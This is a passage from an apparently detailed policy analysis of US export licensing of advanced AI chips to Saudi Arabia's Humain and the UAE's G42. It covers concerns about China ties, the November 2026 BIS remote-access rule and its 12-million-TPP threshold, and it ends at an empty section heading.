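The administration answered in general terms, without explaining what the safeguards on the deals were. National Security Council spokesman James Hewitt told Axios that leading the world in AI and keeping technology from adversaries were "not mutually exclusive". The Commerce and State departments said there would be safeguards and that foreign data centres would need US-approved operators, according to The Media Line's *Senate Democrats Warn Against AI Chip Deals With Gulf States*. Sacks told Fox Business that the deals had "extensive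 security requirements".

Approval of the operator is the most concrete of these promises, but it is unclear what it meant for Humain. The US might have required an American company to run the data centres, or it might have vetted and accepted Humain. Humain seems to run at least some of the machines itself. When new AMD systems started up in August 2026, Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, said they showed the company's ability to "build, operate and deliver advanced AI infrastructure", according to The National's *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (2026).

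Some Republicans also voiced concern in May, according to The Cipher Brief, a national security news site. But after the US approved the chips, the House Republican Policy Committee supported the wider partnership with Saudi Arabia in a policy paper and pointed to safeguards for US technology.

### Six months without a licence

At a House hearing on 12 June 2025, Kessler gave the fullest official account of what the US would require. According to Nimitz Tech (2025), a newsletter that summarises technology hearings, he said the Middle East agreements had not suspended any export controls and that every shipment still needed authorisation from BIS. Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a California Democrat, asked whether he would insist on binding security agreements with Saudi Arabia and the UAE before approving exports. Kessler committed to rigorous security requirements for every licensed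 export of AI chips, which leaves open whether the governments themselves would have to sign anything.

When she then asked what the requirements would involve, he listed trusted data centre operators, physical safeguards, staff checks, and "know your customer" checks, in which the operator finds out who its customers really are. Physical safeguards and staff checks make theft harder and may reduce leaks of know-how. Customer checks could stop a Chinese company from renting the chips under another name. None of these measures would affect a Saudi fund's shares in a Chinese company.

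By July, the Commerce Department had not approved any chips for Saudi Arabia or the UAE under the new deals, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Middle East Eye. The outlet also reported that fears about China were holding up the Emirati sale. Amin said in late October that he had given US officials detailed guarantees about Humain, including the one on Huawei equipment.

A dispute over China may not explain the whole delay. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* had suggested in May that sceptics might slow the licences down or add conditions. But Kessler told the June hearing that BIS was probably taking longer over applications in general, because he had ordered closer scrutiny after years in which officials approved bad ones. Humain's paperwork may not have been ready either.

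*Buying a brain*, an article in the Saudi-owned magazine Al Majalla, supports the explanation about paperwork. It said Washington became more willing to issue licences after Riyadh submitted a full plan for installing and running the chips at Humain's sites, with a level of detail "previously lacking". It also said Humain's first large data centre would open in early 2026, so the company might have had nowhere to put most of the chips much before then.

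Al Majalla reported that negotiators discussed storage, the network around the chips and who would have access to them, and that the US ruled out Chinese equipment in the data centres. It said the Saudis accepted safeguards but refused any arrangement that would compromise their "technological sovereignty". This is the most detailed public description of the terms, but the magazine gave no source for it. The magazine also put the number of chips at nearly 18,000. That was Nvidia's figure from May, and the Commerce Department had approved about twice as many by the time the article appeared.

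### The agreements of November 2025

Humain still had no approval when Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman reached Washington on 18 November. Amin was going to the White House that week to help argue for approval, according to Bloomberg Government's *MBS’s Pivot to AI Hinges on Trump Deal to Import US Chips* (2025). When reporters asked Trump about the chips, he said, "We are working on that," and that the deal would involve "certain levels of chips".

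A Bloomberg story in The Japan Times (2025), citing people familiar with the talks, reported that under a wider AI agreement, the US government would look favourably on applications to export a negotiated volume of chips. If that is right, the two governments settled roughly how many chips Saudi Arabia would get before BIS formally approved them. US officials therefore probably weighed Saudi Arabia's ties with China largely during those talks, where chips were one item in a large package.

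The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the November agreements lists a defence agreement, future deliveries of F-35 fighter jets, a sale of nearly 300 tanks, and cooperation on nuclear energy and critical minerals. Saudi Arabia also raised its investment pledge from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion. Some of this probably affected the decision on Humain, but no official has said that the US accepted a risk over China in return for investment or arms sales. Kessler had told the June hearing that BIS based its controls only on national security and foreign policy.

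In the same document, the White House said the two countries had signed an AI memorandum of understanding that gave Saudi Arabia access to leading American systems "while protecting U.S. technology from foreign influence". This is the closest any official text from that week comes to mentioning China. "Foreign influence" probably refers mainly to China, but it could also cover Russia or Iran. Kelley reports in *U.S. and Saudi Arabia commit to new AI agreement* that the White House had no further details when a reporter asked.

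On 19 November, Rubio and the Saudi foreign minister, Prince Faisal bin Farhan, signed the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia and US sign ‘Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership’* (2025). This may be the memorandum under another name or a second agreement. In their *Joint Statement* (2025), the two governments said the partnership covered the supply of advanced semiconductors, AI infrastructure and applications, training and investment.

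The governments also said that Saudi Arabia would build clusters of AI technology to serve "local, regional, and global demand". Global demand includes China's, but the governments did not mention China or say which foreign customers Saudi data centres could accept.

### What the Commerce Department approved

Later the same day, the Commerce Department announced that it had authorised exports to Humain and G42, allowing each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, or 70,000 in total. Some news reports, including Profit by Pakistan Today's *US clears $1 billion Nvidia chip sales to Gulf state–backed AI firms* (2025), mistakenly gave 35,000 as the total for both companies.

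The 35,000 chips were a small start by Humain's standards. A gigawatt can power roughly 500,000 such chips, according to the Middle East Institute, so 35,000 would use about 70 megawatts, or about one-seventh of the 500-megawatt project that Humain and Nvidia had announced in May. On the day of the approval, Humain announced a plan to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, according to The National's *US approves export of Nvidia AI chips to UAE and Saudi Arabia*, although some would go to data centres in the United States and need no export licence.

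The department gave its reasons in two sentences. It said the approvals would promote "continued American AI dominance and global technological leadership", in line with Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, and that they followed the partnership agreements with the two countries. It did not mention Sacks's main argument, that Saudi Arabia would otherwise have bought from Huawei, but its promise to keep supporting exports of the "American AI technology stack" fits his view.

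The stated conditions are also brief. Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and BIS "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements" and would monitor compliance. The present tense suggests that some details were still under discussion. But Amin wrote on LinkedIn that Humain had received "the full export control approvals" for Nvidia's latest processors, according to Middle East AI News' *US approves up to 70,000 advanced AI chips for G42, HUMAIN*. Both statements could be true if BIS had granted the licences but was still working out how Humain would report on its use of the chips.

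The department's statement does not mention China, but that is weak evidence that officials ignored the subject when they approved Humain's chips. The same statement covers chips for G42 and omits China there too, even though US officials and members of Congress had argued openly about G42's Chinese ties for more than a year and the company had promised to drop Chinese suppliers.

*US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain*, another Bloomberg story republished by NDTV Profit, reported that the approvals followed "months of negotiations that focused in part on China-related risks". People familiar with the agreements said the agreements included terms to keep sensitive technology from being diverted to adversary nations, but wouldn't describe the conditions on the chips. Some security officials in the administration still worried that the computing power could benefit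 China's military.

Democrats objected again. On 20 November, Krishnamoorthi called the decision "an extraordinary national security mistake" and said the chips would go to firms "with deep ties to Beijing" (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, *Krishnamoorthi*, 2025). That description fit G42's history better than Humain's. Humain was six months old, and its best-known Chinese partnership, with MiniMax, was almost ten months away, though its owner, PIF, and its future shareholder, Aramco, did have extensive business in China.

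Kamlager-Dove criticised the sale of 70,000 chips at a hearing the same month, saying national security should "never be for sale", Medill on the Hill's *House committee warns export control loopholes are accelerating China's chipmaking* (2025) reported. She also asked for a classified briefing on the Saudi chips, according to Citizen Portal, which produces automated summaries of public meetings. It is not known whether she got one.

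### Which Saudi ties did officials raise?

The evidence is much better for Huawei than for any other Chinese company.

| Tie | Evidence that US officials raised it in the 2025 talks | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei hardware in the same buildings as US chips | Anonymous accounts of the talks | The US delegation refused, and Humain promised not to buy Huawei equipment |
| Huawei Cloud in Riyadh | None about the cloud service itself | No known change |
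| Chinese customers using the chips remotely | Anonymous accounts, and Kessler's testimony on customer checks | The accord reportedly bars Chinese firms, but its text is secret |
| Prosperity7's stake in Zhipu | None | No known request to sell |
| Alat's deal with Lenovo | None | No known change |
| Aramco's refineries and oil sales | None | No known request to cut back |

#### Huawei

US negotiators limited their objections to Huawei hardware in the same data centres as American chips, and Humain's public promise was about its own purchases. Nobody has reported that the negotiators asked the Saudi government to close Huawei's cloud region or stop ministries from using it. They may have thought this unnecessary because Huawei's servers are in other buildings, or they may have expected the Saudis to refuse.

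The hardware in the Saudi suggestion might even have belonged to a cloud operator. Bloomberg's sources said only that it was not AI chips, so it could have been network switches, storage or other equipment.

#### Zhipu

BIS had put Zhipu on the Entity List ten months before it approved Humain's chips, and Prosperity7's investment in Zhipu was already public. Someone reviewing Humain's application therefore probably knew of the Saudi stake. They may not have thought it relevant, because Prosperity7 belonged to Aramco, which did not yet own any of Humain.

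News of the Zhipu investment came out in the same month of 2024 as reports that the US was slowing chip exports to the Middle East, and Al-Monitor (2024) covered the two together. The timing makes a link between them look stronger than it is. A person close to Prosperity7 had told the *Financial Times* that the Saudis did not want Silicon Valley "dominating this industry". US officials probably disliked the remark, but there is no report that they held up a licence because of it.

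During the Biden administration, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign stakes in American companies for security risks, had made the same fund, Prosperity7, sell its shares in the American AI chip startup Rain AI, according to Bloomberg's *US Compels Saudi Fund to Exit AI Chip Startup Backed by Altman* (2023). The committee could not order the fund to sell its stake in Zhipu, because Zhipu is a Beijing company, and there is no sign that officials used Humain's chips to bargain for a sale.

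#### Lenovo and Aramco

US officials pressed the Saudis over Chinese technology in 2024, when Alat's then chief executive offered to divest from China if the US objected. No public account of the 2025 talks mentions Alat or Lenovo. By then the Lenovo deal had closed, and Humain had replaced Alat as the Saudi company that most needed American technology.

Aramco's refineries and oil sales come up only indirectly, through frequent references by reporters and members of Congress to the Gulf's close trade with China, which in Saudi Arabia's case is largely oil. An official could treat that trade as a reason to doubt Saudi promises, but asking Riyadh to give it up for 35,000 chips would have been odd. Tech Report argued that Aramco's work with DeepSeek was a reason to doubt that Chinese companies would stay out of Saudi data centres, but it did not attribute that argument to any official.

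Officials seem to have treated Saudi Arabia's ties with China mainly as a security problem at Humain's data centres. That would explain why they fought over Huawei hardware and Chinese customers but apparently made no demands about the investments. This focus also fits a licensing system built around the chips themselves. It remains an inference, however, because a private demand about investments might not have become public.

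### Humain's chips since the approval

The Commerce Department does not appear to have announced another licence for Humain, or any change to its conditions, between the approval and early December 2026. Humain has meanwhile started using advanced chips in Saudi Arabia. Its cloud service, which runs on Nvidia B300 systems, was serving government and business customers by September 2026, according to TelecomTV.

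The approval attracted customers quickly. Amit Jain, who runs Luma AI, a California video AI company, told Semafor in February 2026 that "the biggest uncertainty that was there is gone". Luma planned to start using Saudi computing power within weeks. Humain had just led a $900 million investment in Luma, so Jain had a good reason to speak well of Humain.

US officials may have approved AMD chips for Humain without announcing it. Humain's AMD systems use MI355X processors, which are powerful enough to need a licence, but in November 2025 Amin had mentioned approvals only for Nvidia's chips. The Commerce Department had expressed the limit as the "equivalent" of 35,000 GB300s, so AMD processors might count towards the same total. AMD may also have obtained a separate licence, which BIS would not normally announce.

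In October 2026 Humain expanded its agreement with Nvidia to add 84 megawatts of computing, including 50 megawatts for an unnamed US customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). The plan involves about 27,000 Nvidia processors and still depends on US export approvals. That number would fit within Humain's original allowance of 35,000 if the company had used little of it, but Humain has not said how many chips it has received, so outsiders can't tell whether it needs a new licence.

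BIS has not said whether it reviewed Aramco's purchase of 49% of Humain, which closed on 1 November 2026. Humain kept raising money after the purchase, and on 9 November Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reported new loans for its expansion.

Kessler testified to the House Foreign Affairs Committee again in July 2026. His written statement, Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, is relevant to the promise to monitor Saudi Arabia and Humain, although it mentions neither. He said that BIS's enforcement staff had more cases and leads than they could handle. BIS had 25 enforcement officials stationed abroad to cover the whole world, and Kessler asked for enough money to have 65. With so few officials abroad, BIS must rely heavily on what Humain reports about itself.

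### What remains secret

Neither government appears to have published the full text of the AI agreement, and the US has not released Humain's licences. The public also can't see the application papers, the guarantees Amin gave, or the advice of the other federal agencies that take part in licensing. It is therefore impossible to tell from the public record whether officials from one agency objected because of Zhipu and their colleagues overruled them.

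The missing licence conditions matter most for judging how officials weighed the ties, because the phrase "rigorous security and reporting requirements" would fit both strict and loose terms. A ban on all Chinese customers and equipment would show that officials took the ties seriously and found a way to contain them, while only requiring Humain to report its customers every few months would suggest that they were less worried or that they gave way.

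Export licences are confidential under US law. But the Export Control Reform Act allows the House Foreign Affairs Committee to publish licence information when withholding it would be against the national interest, as Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026) explains. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Mast, used that power on 19 November 2026, exactly a year after the Humain approval, to release records of chip licences for China. He does not appear to have released any for Saudi Arabia.

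## Can Chinese companies rent US chips in Saudi data centres?

Chinese companies can rent a small amount of US computing power in Saudi Arabia without triggering the general US rule on remote access, which took effect on 19 November 2026. The limit is roughly three racks of Nvidia's GB300 system, shared among all of a data centre's Chinese customers. Above that, the supplier or the operator needs a licence from BIS.

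A Saudi operator may have less freedom than the general rule allows, because BIS can set stricter limits on customers in the operator's chip licence. The 2025 Saudi accord reportedly bars Chinese firms from using the chips. If Humain's licence contains such a ban, it applies despite the general rule.

### How renting escaped the controls

BIS's older rules covered where chips went and who received them, but did not clearly cover who used them over a network. Paul Triolo of the consultancy Albright Stonebridge told Pak (2026) that companies in South-East Asia could therefore buy the chips legally and rent them to Chinese companies (*U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips*). Megaspeed, the Singapore company that Washington was preparing to blacklist, rented chips to Chinese companies from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere, according to Global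 News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*.

The gap was narrower in Saudi Arabia because BIS had to approve chip exports there first and could ask who would use the chips. But if a licence set no conditions on customers, the general rules did not clearly stop a Saudi operator from renting the chips to a Chinese company.

Lawyers and officials disagree about how much of this renting was legal. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called it a loophole that China had been exploiting "for years", according to the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) says more cautiously that the older rules "arguably" failed to prevent remote access.

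BIS now says the largest rentals violated its older headquarters rule, which covers chips sent "for an entity" based in China. In the preamble to the new rule, BIS wrote that this always included cases where a Chinese company was the main remote user of a data centre, with more than 50% of its total computing power, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). It told companies that had broken the older rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past rentals "contestable", and they are hard to reconcile with BIS's earlier advice that selling computing capacity was not an export.

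The older 50% test could still apply to a small Saudi data centre. An operator that rented its only two racks of GB300s to a Chinese company would be under the new rule's threshold but would fail the older test. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reported that Nvidia told data centre operators in early November that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, so Nvidia seems to have had the same limit in mind.

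BIS had already begun to address remote access in its January 2026 rule on chip sales to China. The rule requires Chinese buyers to screen their customers to prevent unauthorised remote use, according to the Federal Register.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the new rule on 16 November as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it. Comments are open until 19 January 2027, so the details could change. Unusually, officials from the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). WilmerHale took this as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue it.

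A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that it knows provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to or for companies based in China, another D:5 country or Macau. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips involved. Hong Kong counts as part of China. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places, so ByteDance could not avoid it by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

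The threshold appears to apply to all such customers together. If two Chinese companies each rented 7 million TPP in the same Saudi data centre, their total of 14 million would exceed the limit.

Data centres also count together if they are "linked", which means a physical or digital network lets them share work as a single pool. If Humain put two GB300 racks for Chinese customers in Riyadh and two in Dammam and ran them as one cloud, all four would count together. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

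WilmerHale found no exception for foreign data centres that American companies run, so the rule covers Amazon's sites in Saudi Arabia as well as Humain's. According to National Law Review, it doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have not left the country. Humain plans to put some of its Nvidia chips in US data centres, and under this particular rule it could rent those to a Chinese company more freely than the ones in Riyadh.

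BIS will consider applications case by case, so a Saudi operator could get approval to serve a Chinese customer above the threshold.

#### Checks on customers

The requirement depends on what the supplier knows, and under US export rules, being aware that something is highly probable counts as knowing it. Suppliers therefore can't protect themselves by not asking. They must find out how a data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone based in China directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS will presume that the supplier knew of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

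Before its next shipment to Humain, for example, Nvidia would have to ask how Humain identifies its customers and their owners. A customer might be a Singapore reseller with clients in Beijing. The rule covers access that a Chinese company gets through such an intermediary, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

The rule is less clear about customers with mixed ownership. The licence requirement refers to a company's headquarters and ultimate parent, while the customer checks also cover control. Holland & Knight thinks BIS may be reading "ultimate parent" broadly to include control as well as ownership. Under that reading, Alibaba's cloud joint venture in Saudi Arabia could count as Chinese if Alibaba controlled it in practice, even if Saudi partners owned most of the shares.

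#### Chips already in the kingdom

The rule can also apply to chips that arrived before it existed. If a Saudi operator uses its processors for local banks and later rents them to a Chinese AI developer, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country. Whether or not the operator imported the chips itself, it needs a licence if the Chinese customer's share is above the threshold.

Operators that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale notes that BIS did not say which existing prohibition such a licence would lift. BIS also describes these operators as providing "significant" computing power but does not define the term, which seems to mean more than 12 million TPP.

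BIS also said the Commerce Department would watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and might respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a less favourable country group. This gives the Saudi government a reason to supervise operators such as Mobily as well as Humain, since one company's Chinese tenants could affect the chip supply of every Saudi operator.

#### The exemption for recommender systems

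Companies do not need a licence for computing power that runs only a "commercial recommender system", which ranks, filters or suggests products or content to users. An online shop's suggestions and a social media feed would both qualify, if someone reports the arrangement to BIS. BIS exempts recommender systems because it says they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption does not cover systems that generate new content.

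#### Doubts about BIS's authority

BIS had supported a bill that would give it explicit power over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale therefore questions whether BIS has the legal authority for every part of the rule. An operator could argue that Congress let BIS regulate goods and technology, but not the service of providing computing power.

That argument would be less useful in Saudi Arabia than in a country where the chips don't require a US licence. Even if a court struck down the rule, BIS could refuse to license chips for Humain, or license them only if Humain limits which customers it serves.

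### How much computing power is 12 million TPP?

The formula for a chip's total processing performance is:

TPP = 2 × M × b

M is the maximum number of multiply-accumulate operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions, and b is the bit length of the numbers. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Chipmakers count this as two operations when they publish speeds, so TPP is the published speed multiplied by the bit length.

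For Nvidia's H100 on 8-bit numbers, the calculation uses the speed without "sparsity", a shortcut that skips some of the multiplications and makes the advertised speed higher:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP per H100

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

An operator could therefore rent up to 757 H100s to Chinese companies and stay under the threshold. The technology site TechCrunch gave a similar figure of about 750, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

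The name GB300 can refer to different amounts of hardware. Nvidia uses it for a unit that combines one general-purpose processor with two B300 AI processors, and a full GB300 rack holds 72 B300s. National Law Review's estimate of 54,000 TPP for one B300 corresponds to 13,500 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers. Nvidia lists a higher speed of about 15,000 trillion for each B300 in its GB300 racks, which gives a TPP of 60,000.

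| Processor | TPP of one processor | Processors needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300, National Law Review's estimate | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia B300 at the speed listed for GB300 racks | 60,000 | 201 |

An operator with exactly three full racks is within the limit by the lower B300 figure, which gives a total TPP of about 11.7 million, but over it by the higher figure, which gives about 13 million.

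The Commerce Department allowed Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. Neither the department's statement nor Observer's *U.S. Approves Advanced Chip Sales to Middle East A.I. Giants* (2025) specifies whether that means 35,000 AI processors or 35,000 pairs. The threshold is about 0.6% of Humain's allowance if it means single processors, or about 0.3% if it means pairs. Either way, Humain could rent fewer than one in 150 of these chips to Chinese companies before this rule required a licence.

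The threshold is also low by other measures. The Middle East Institute estimates that one gigawatt can power 500,000 such chips, so 223 would use less than half a megawatt. Humain's expanded agreement with Nvidia in October 2026 was for 84 megawatts. Under the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule, one customer could have bought 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the threshold.

But TPP measures how fast chips work, not how much work they do in total, so a customer under the threshold could run its chips all year. By a rule-of-thumb estimate, the Arabic training of humain-m3, the model Humain commissioned from MiniMax, needed roughly 100,000 H100-hours. A Chinese company with 757 H100s could do that much training in a little over five days, and could repeat it nearly 70 times in a year. The rule would prevent the company from renting a cluster of tens of thousands of chips to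 train a leading model quickly, but would leave it enough to adapt existing models.

The threshold is also hard to apply to customers that never rent a whole chip. Many companies pay for each request they send to a model, and the operator's servers handle their requests alongside everyone else's. BIS could count only the share of the chips that Chinese customers use, or every chip that might handle one of their requests. The second method would put almost any large shared service with a few Chinese users over the threshold.

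### Applying the rule to three Saudi cases

The conclusions in the three cases below are interpretations of the BIS rule, and BIS could interpret it differently. All three cases assume the chips are advanced US chips and leave out any stricter conditions in the Saudi operator's licence.

The outcome often depends on the words "to or for". A data centre provides access "to" a Chinese company when the company uses the chips itself. "For" is broader: according to Holland & Knight, BIS explained in the preamble that it includes a non-Chinese customer that trains AI models for a Chinese company, helps to train them, or is "providing SI models to a D:5 company". (SI, short for super intelligence, is the rule's term for AI.) Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) gives a similar interpretation.

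#### ByteDance rents capacity for a chatbot

If ByteDance rented 300 B300s from a Saudi company to run a chatbot, the Saudi company would need a licence. ByteDance has its headquarters in China, it would be using the chips directly, and 300 B300s have a TPP of at least 16 million. The licence would be needed even if all of the chatbot's users were Saudi, because the rule is based on the computing power ByteDance gets.

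The exemption for recommender systems would not cover a chatbot, because a chatbot generates text. ByteDance could use the same 300 processors to choose which videos TikTok shows people, as long as the processors did nothing else and the arrangement was reported to BIS. An inspector would find it hard to tell the two uses apart by looking at the servers, so BIS would depend on the operator's records.

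ByteDance could run a modest chatbot without crossing the threshold. National Law Review estimates that 27 servers with eight B300s each would not cross it. One such server has enough memory to hold a model as large as humain-m3.

It is less clear whether ByteDance could rent 27 servers from each of several Saudi operators. The rule counts the total computing power within a data centre or across linked ones, so operators with unconnected sites would each seem to be within the limit. But if ByteDance used its own software to run the servers as one system, BIS could argue that the sites were digitally linked. An operator might not know that ByteDance had rented from its competitors.

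BytePlus, ByteDance's cloud business, plans a service with Mobily that raises a different problem. If BytePlus operated Mobily's servers and sold the capacity to Saudi companies, Mobily could say that the real users were Saudi. But BytePlus would still control the machines, which looks like access "to" a Chinese company. If BytePlus owned the chips, it would need a licence for even one B300 under the older headquarters rule.

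#### MiniMax staff train a model on Humain's chips

Humain would probably need a licence if MiniMax's engineers logged in to one of its data centres and used more than 12 million TPP to train a model that Humain had ordered. Humain could argue that the computing power was for a Saudi company, because Humain would receive the model. But access "to" a Chinese company is enough by itself to require a licence, and the engineers would have that access whoever owned the model.

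Some doubt remains because BIS's explanation covers a non-Chinese company training a model for a Chinese one, not a Chinese contractor working for a Saudi client. Humain might argue that MiniMax's engineers were operating the chips on its behalf, as an outside technician might during a repair. That argument would be less convincing if MiniMax kept a copy of the trained model for its own products.

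Humain could reduce the risk by having its own employees run the training with MiniMax's software. The rule depends on where a company is based, so a Chinese engineer employed by Humain would not count as MiniMax. Humain could also limit MiniMax to a cluster under the threshold, which could still finish a job like humain-m3's Arabic training within a week.

Nobody has disclosed whether humain-m3 was trained on Humain's chips. If it was, the new threshold did not apply, because Humain launched the model 11 weeks before the rule took effect. Any limits in Humain's licence could still apply, as could BIS's 50% test if MiniMax was the main user of a whole data centre. The new rule would matter if MiniMax's engineers returned to train the next version.

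Humain also plans to publish humain-m3's weights, which would let Chinese companies download the model. The phrase "providing SI models to a D:5 company", read literally, might cover this. But BIS probably meant training a model for a particular Chinese client, not publishing one, because a developer cannot choose who downloads a published model, and the same rule removed the AI Diffusion Rule's control on exporting model weights.

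#### Humain runs a Chinese open-weight model for Saudi customers

Humain would probably not need a licence under the new rule to run a Chinese open-weight model for a Saudi ministry, because the rule concerns who receives access to the chips, regardless of who made the model. Humain and the ministry would use the chips, and the Chinese developer would get no computing power. The same would apply to the 3-trillion-parameter model that Humain has promised for December 2026, if it turns out to be Chinese.

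The answer could change if the developer received something the chips produced. For example, Humain might use the model to generate millions of sample answers and send them to the developer for training its next model. BIS could reasonably say that Humain had used those chips "for" a Chinese company. A licence fee would be different, because the developer would receive money, not computing power.

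Humain would also have to know who its local customers were. The Riyadh branch of a Chinese construction company might look like a Saudi customer, but its use would count towards the 12 million because its parent is in China.

An older warning makes this case less certain than the rule alone suggests. In May 2025, the Commerce Department warned against using US chips for "training and inference of Chinese AI models", according to CNA's *What's at stake as the US gives Saudis access*. Inference means running a trained model to answer users, as Humain does with humain-m3. However, the warning did not create a licence requirement, and it is unclear whether it covers a Chinese model that a Saudi company runs for Saudi users. Humain's own licence could settle that question.

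### Demand from Chinese customers

Chinese AI developers have good reason to want US chips abroad. Triolo told Pak that the developers still preferred Nvidia's chips and that Chinese chipmakers had not kept up with demand, though he thought this could start to change in 2027. The November rule also made their usual route harder, because chips now need a licence to enter Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand unless the recipient is a US company. Some of that demand could move to the Gulf, but a developer trying to avoid US licensing would gain little by going to Saudi Arabia, where every buyer already needs a licence.

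The known Chinese cloud deals in the kingdom mostly involve companies that want to sell computing power there rather than rent it to train their own models. BytePlus comes closest to renting, since it plans to use Mobily's data centres. The two companies have not said which processors they will install. A tenth of the $150 million they plan to spend would buy around 375 B300s at about $40,000 each, well above the threshold.

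Humain's largest known customers are American. Elon Musk's xAI plans to use a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia with Nvidia chips, Observer reported. This leaves Humain less capacity to fill with other tenants, but it does not entirely remove the question of Chinese users. If an American tenant used Saudi chips to train a model and then supplied it to a company in Beijing, that computing power could count towards the threshold under BIS's reading of "for". Humain would therefore need to know something about its tenants' customers.

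Turning Chinese companies away could also strain Saudi Arabia's relations with Beijing. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun accused the US of interfering in China's technological cooperation with other countries and said China would take "necessary measures" to protect its interests, according to Global News. He did not mention Saudi Arabia, but a Saudi operator that refused a Chinese customer because of the rule would be enforcing a US restriction on a company from China, the kingdom's largest oil buyer.

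## Why does the UAE now have easier access to US chips than Saudi Arabia?

In July 2026, BIS let the UAE's government and a short list of companies receive advanced US chips without a licence. Saudi buyers still need one. BIS explained its decision by citing the UAE's military partnership with the United States, its controls against diversion and its investment in America. It did not mention that G42, the UAE's leading AI company, had publicly broken with its Chinese suppliers more than two years earlier, although the easier access could look like a reward for that break.

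### G42's break with China

G42 is an AI company in Abu Dhabi whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the UAE's national security adviser. Huawei had supplied G42 with servers and other data centre equipment, and G42 owned about $100 million of shares in ByteDance, according to Fortune. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that US officials had warned G42 that they feared China was using the relationship for espionage.

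The next month, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the *Financial Times* that the company would phase out Chinese hardware. "We cannot work with both sides," he said. He also gave the commercial reason that Chinese companies did not lead in AI.

In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, the Republican who then chaired the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, accused G42 of "active relationships" with Huawei and other blacklisted organisations. G42 replied that such partnerships were standard practice among global technology companies, according to Space War, a military news site. In February G42's investment arm, 42XFund, told the *Financial Times* that it had withdrawn from all its investments in China, including ByteDance, according to DailyAI's *Abu Dhabi-based AI firm G42 cuts ties with Chinese firms* (2024).

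In April 2024, Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake (Microsoft, 2024). Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, and G42 agreed to move its data platform and other essential infrastructure to Microsoft's cloud. The two companies also signed a binding security agreement, drafted in consultation with both governments.

G42's break with China seems to have been part of a bargain with Washington. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft invests $1.5B in UAE-based AI company G42* (2024) cites press reports that the investment "required negotiation" with the Biden administration, that G42 agreed to remove Huawei hardware, and that it had reached an understanding with the Commerce Department in 2023 to scale back in China. Lim's *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment* (2024) reports that Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser,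 later called the deal a "positive development" because it pushed out Huawei. His remark is the best evidence that the break mattered to US officials, but he was speaking for the previous administration, and about an investment rather than a chip licence.

#### How complete was it?

In July 2024 another Abu Dhabi investment firm, Lunate, took over 42XFund, which still had stakes in units of ByteDance and the Chinese retailer JD.com, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Abu Dhabi Investment Firm Lunate Takes On AI Firm G42's China Fund* (2024). Those stakes are hard to reconcile with the fund's claim in February that it had left China, unless it meant only that the holdings would leave G42. Sheikh Tahnoon also oversees Lunate. Bloomberg could not establish exactly what G42 had promised to do with its Chinese assets, so it is unclear whether the transfer broke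 the promise.

In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that US intelligence agencies had learned in 2022 that technology from G42 had reached Huawei and helped China extend the range of its air-to-air missiles. It was unclear whether G42 knew of the military use, according to Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles*. G42 called the claims "false and defamatory allegations", according to The Week's *UAE allegedly gave China the key PL-15 missile tech* (2025). The alleged transfer predates the break, so it is a reason to distrust G42's past conduct but not evidence that the company broke its commitments.

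### The July 2026 rule

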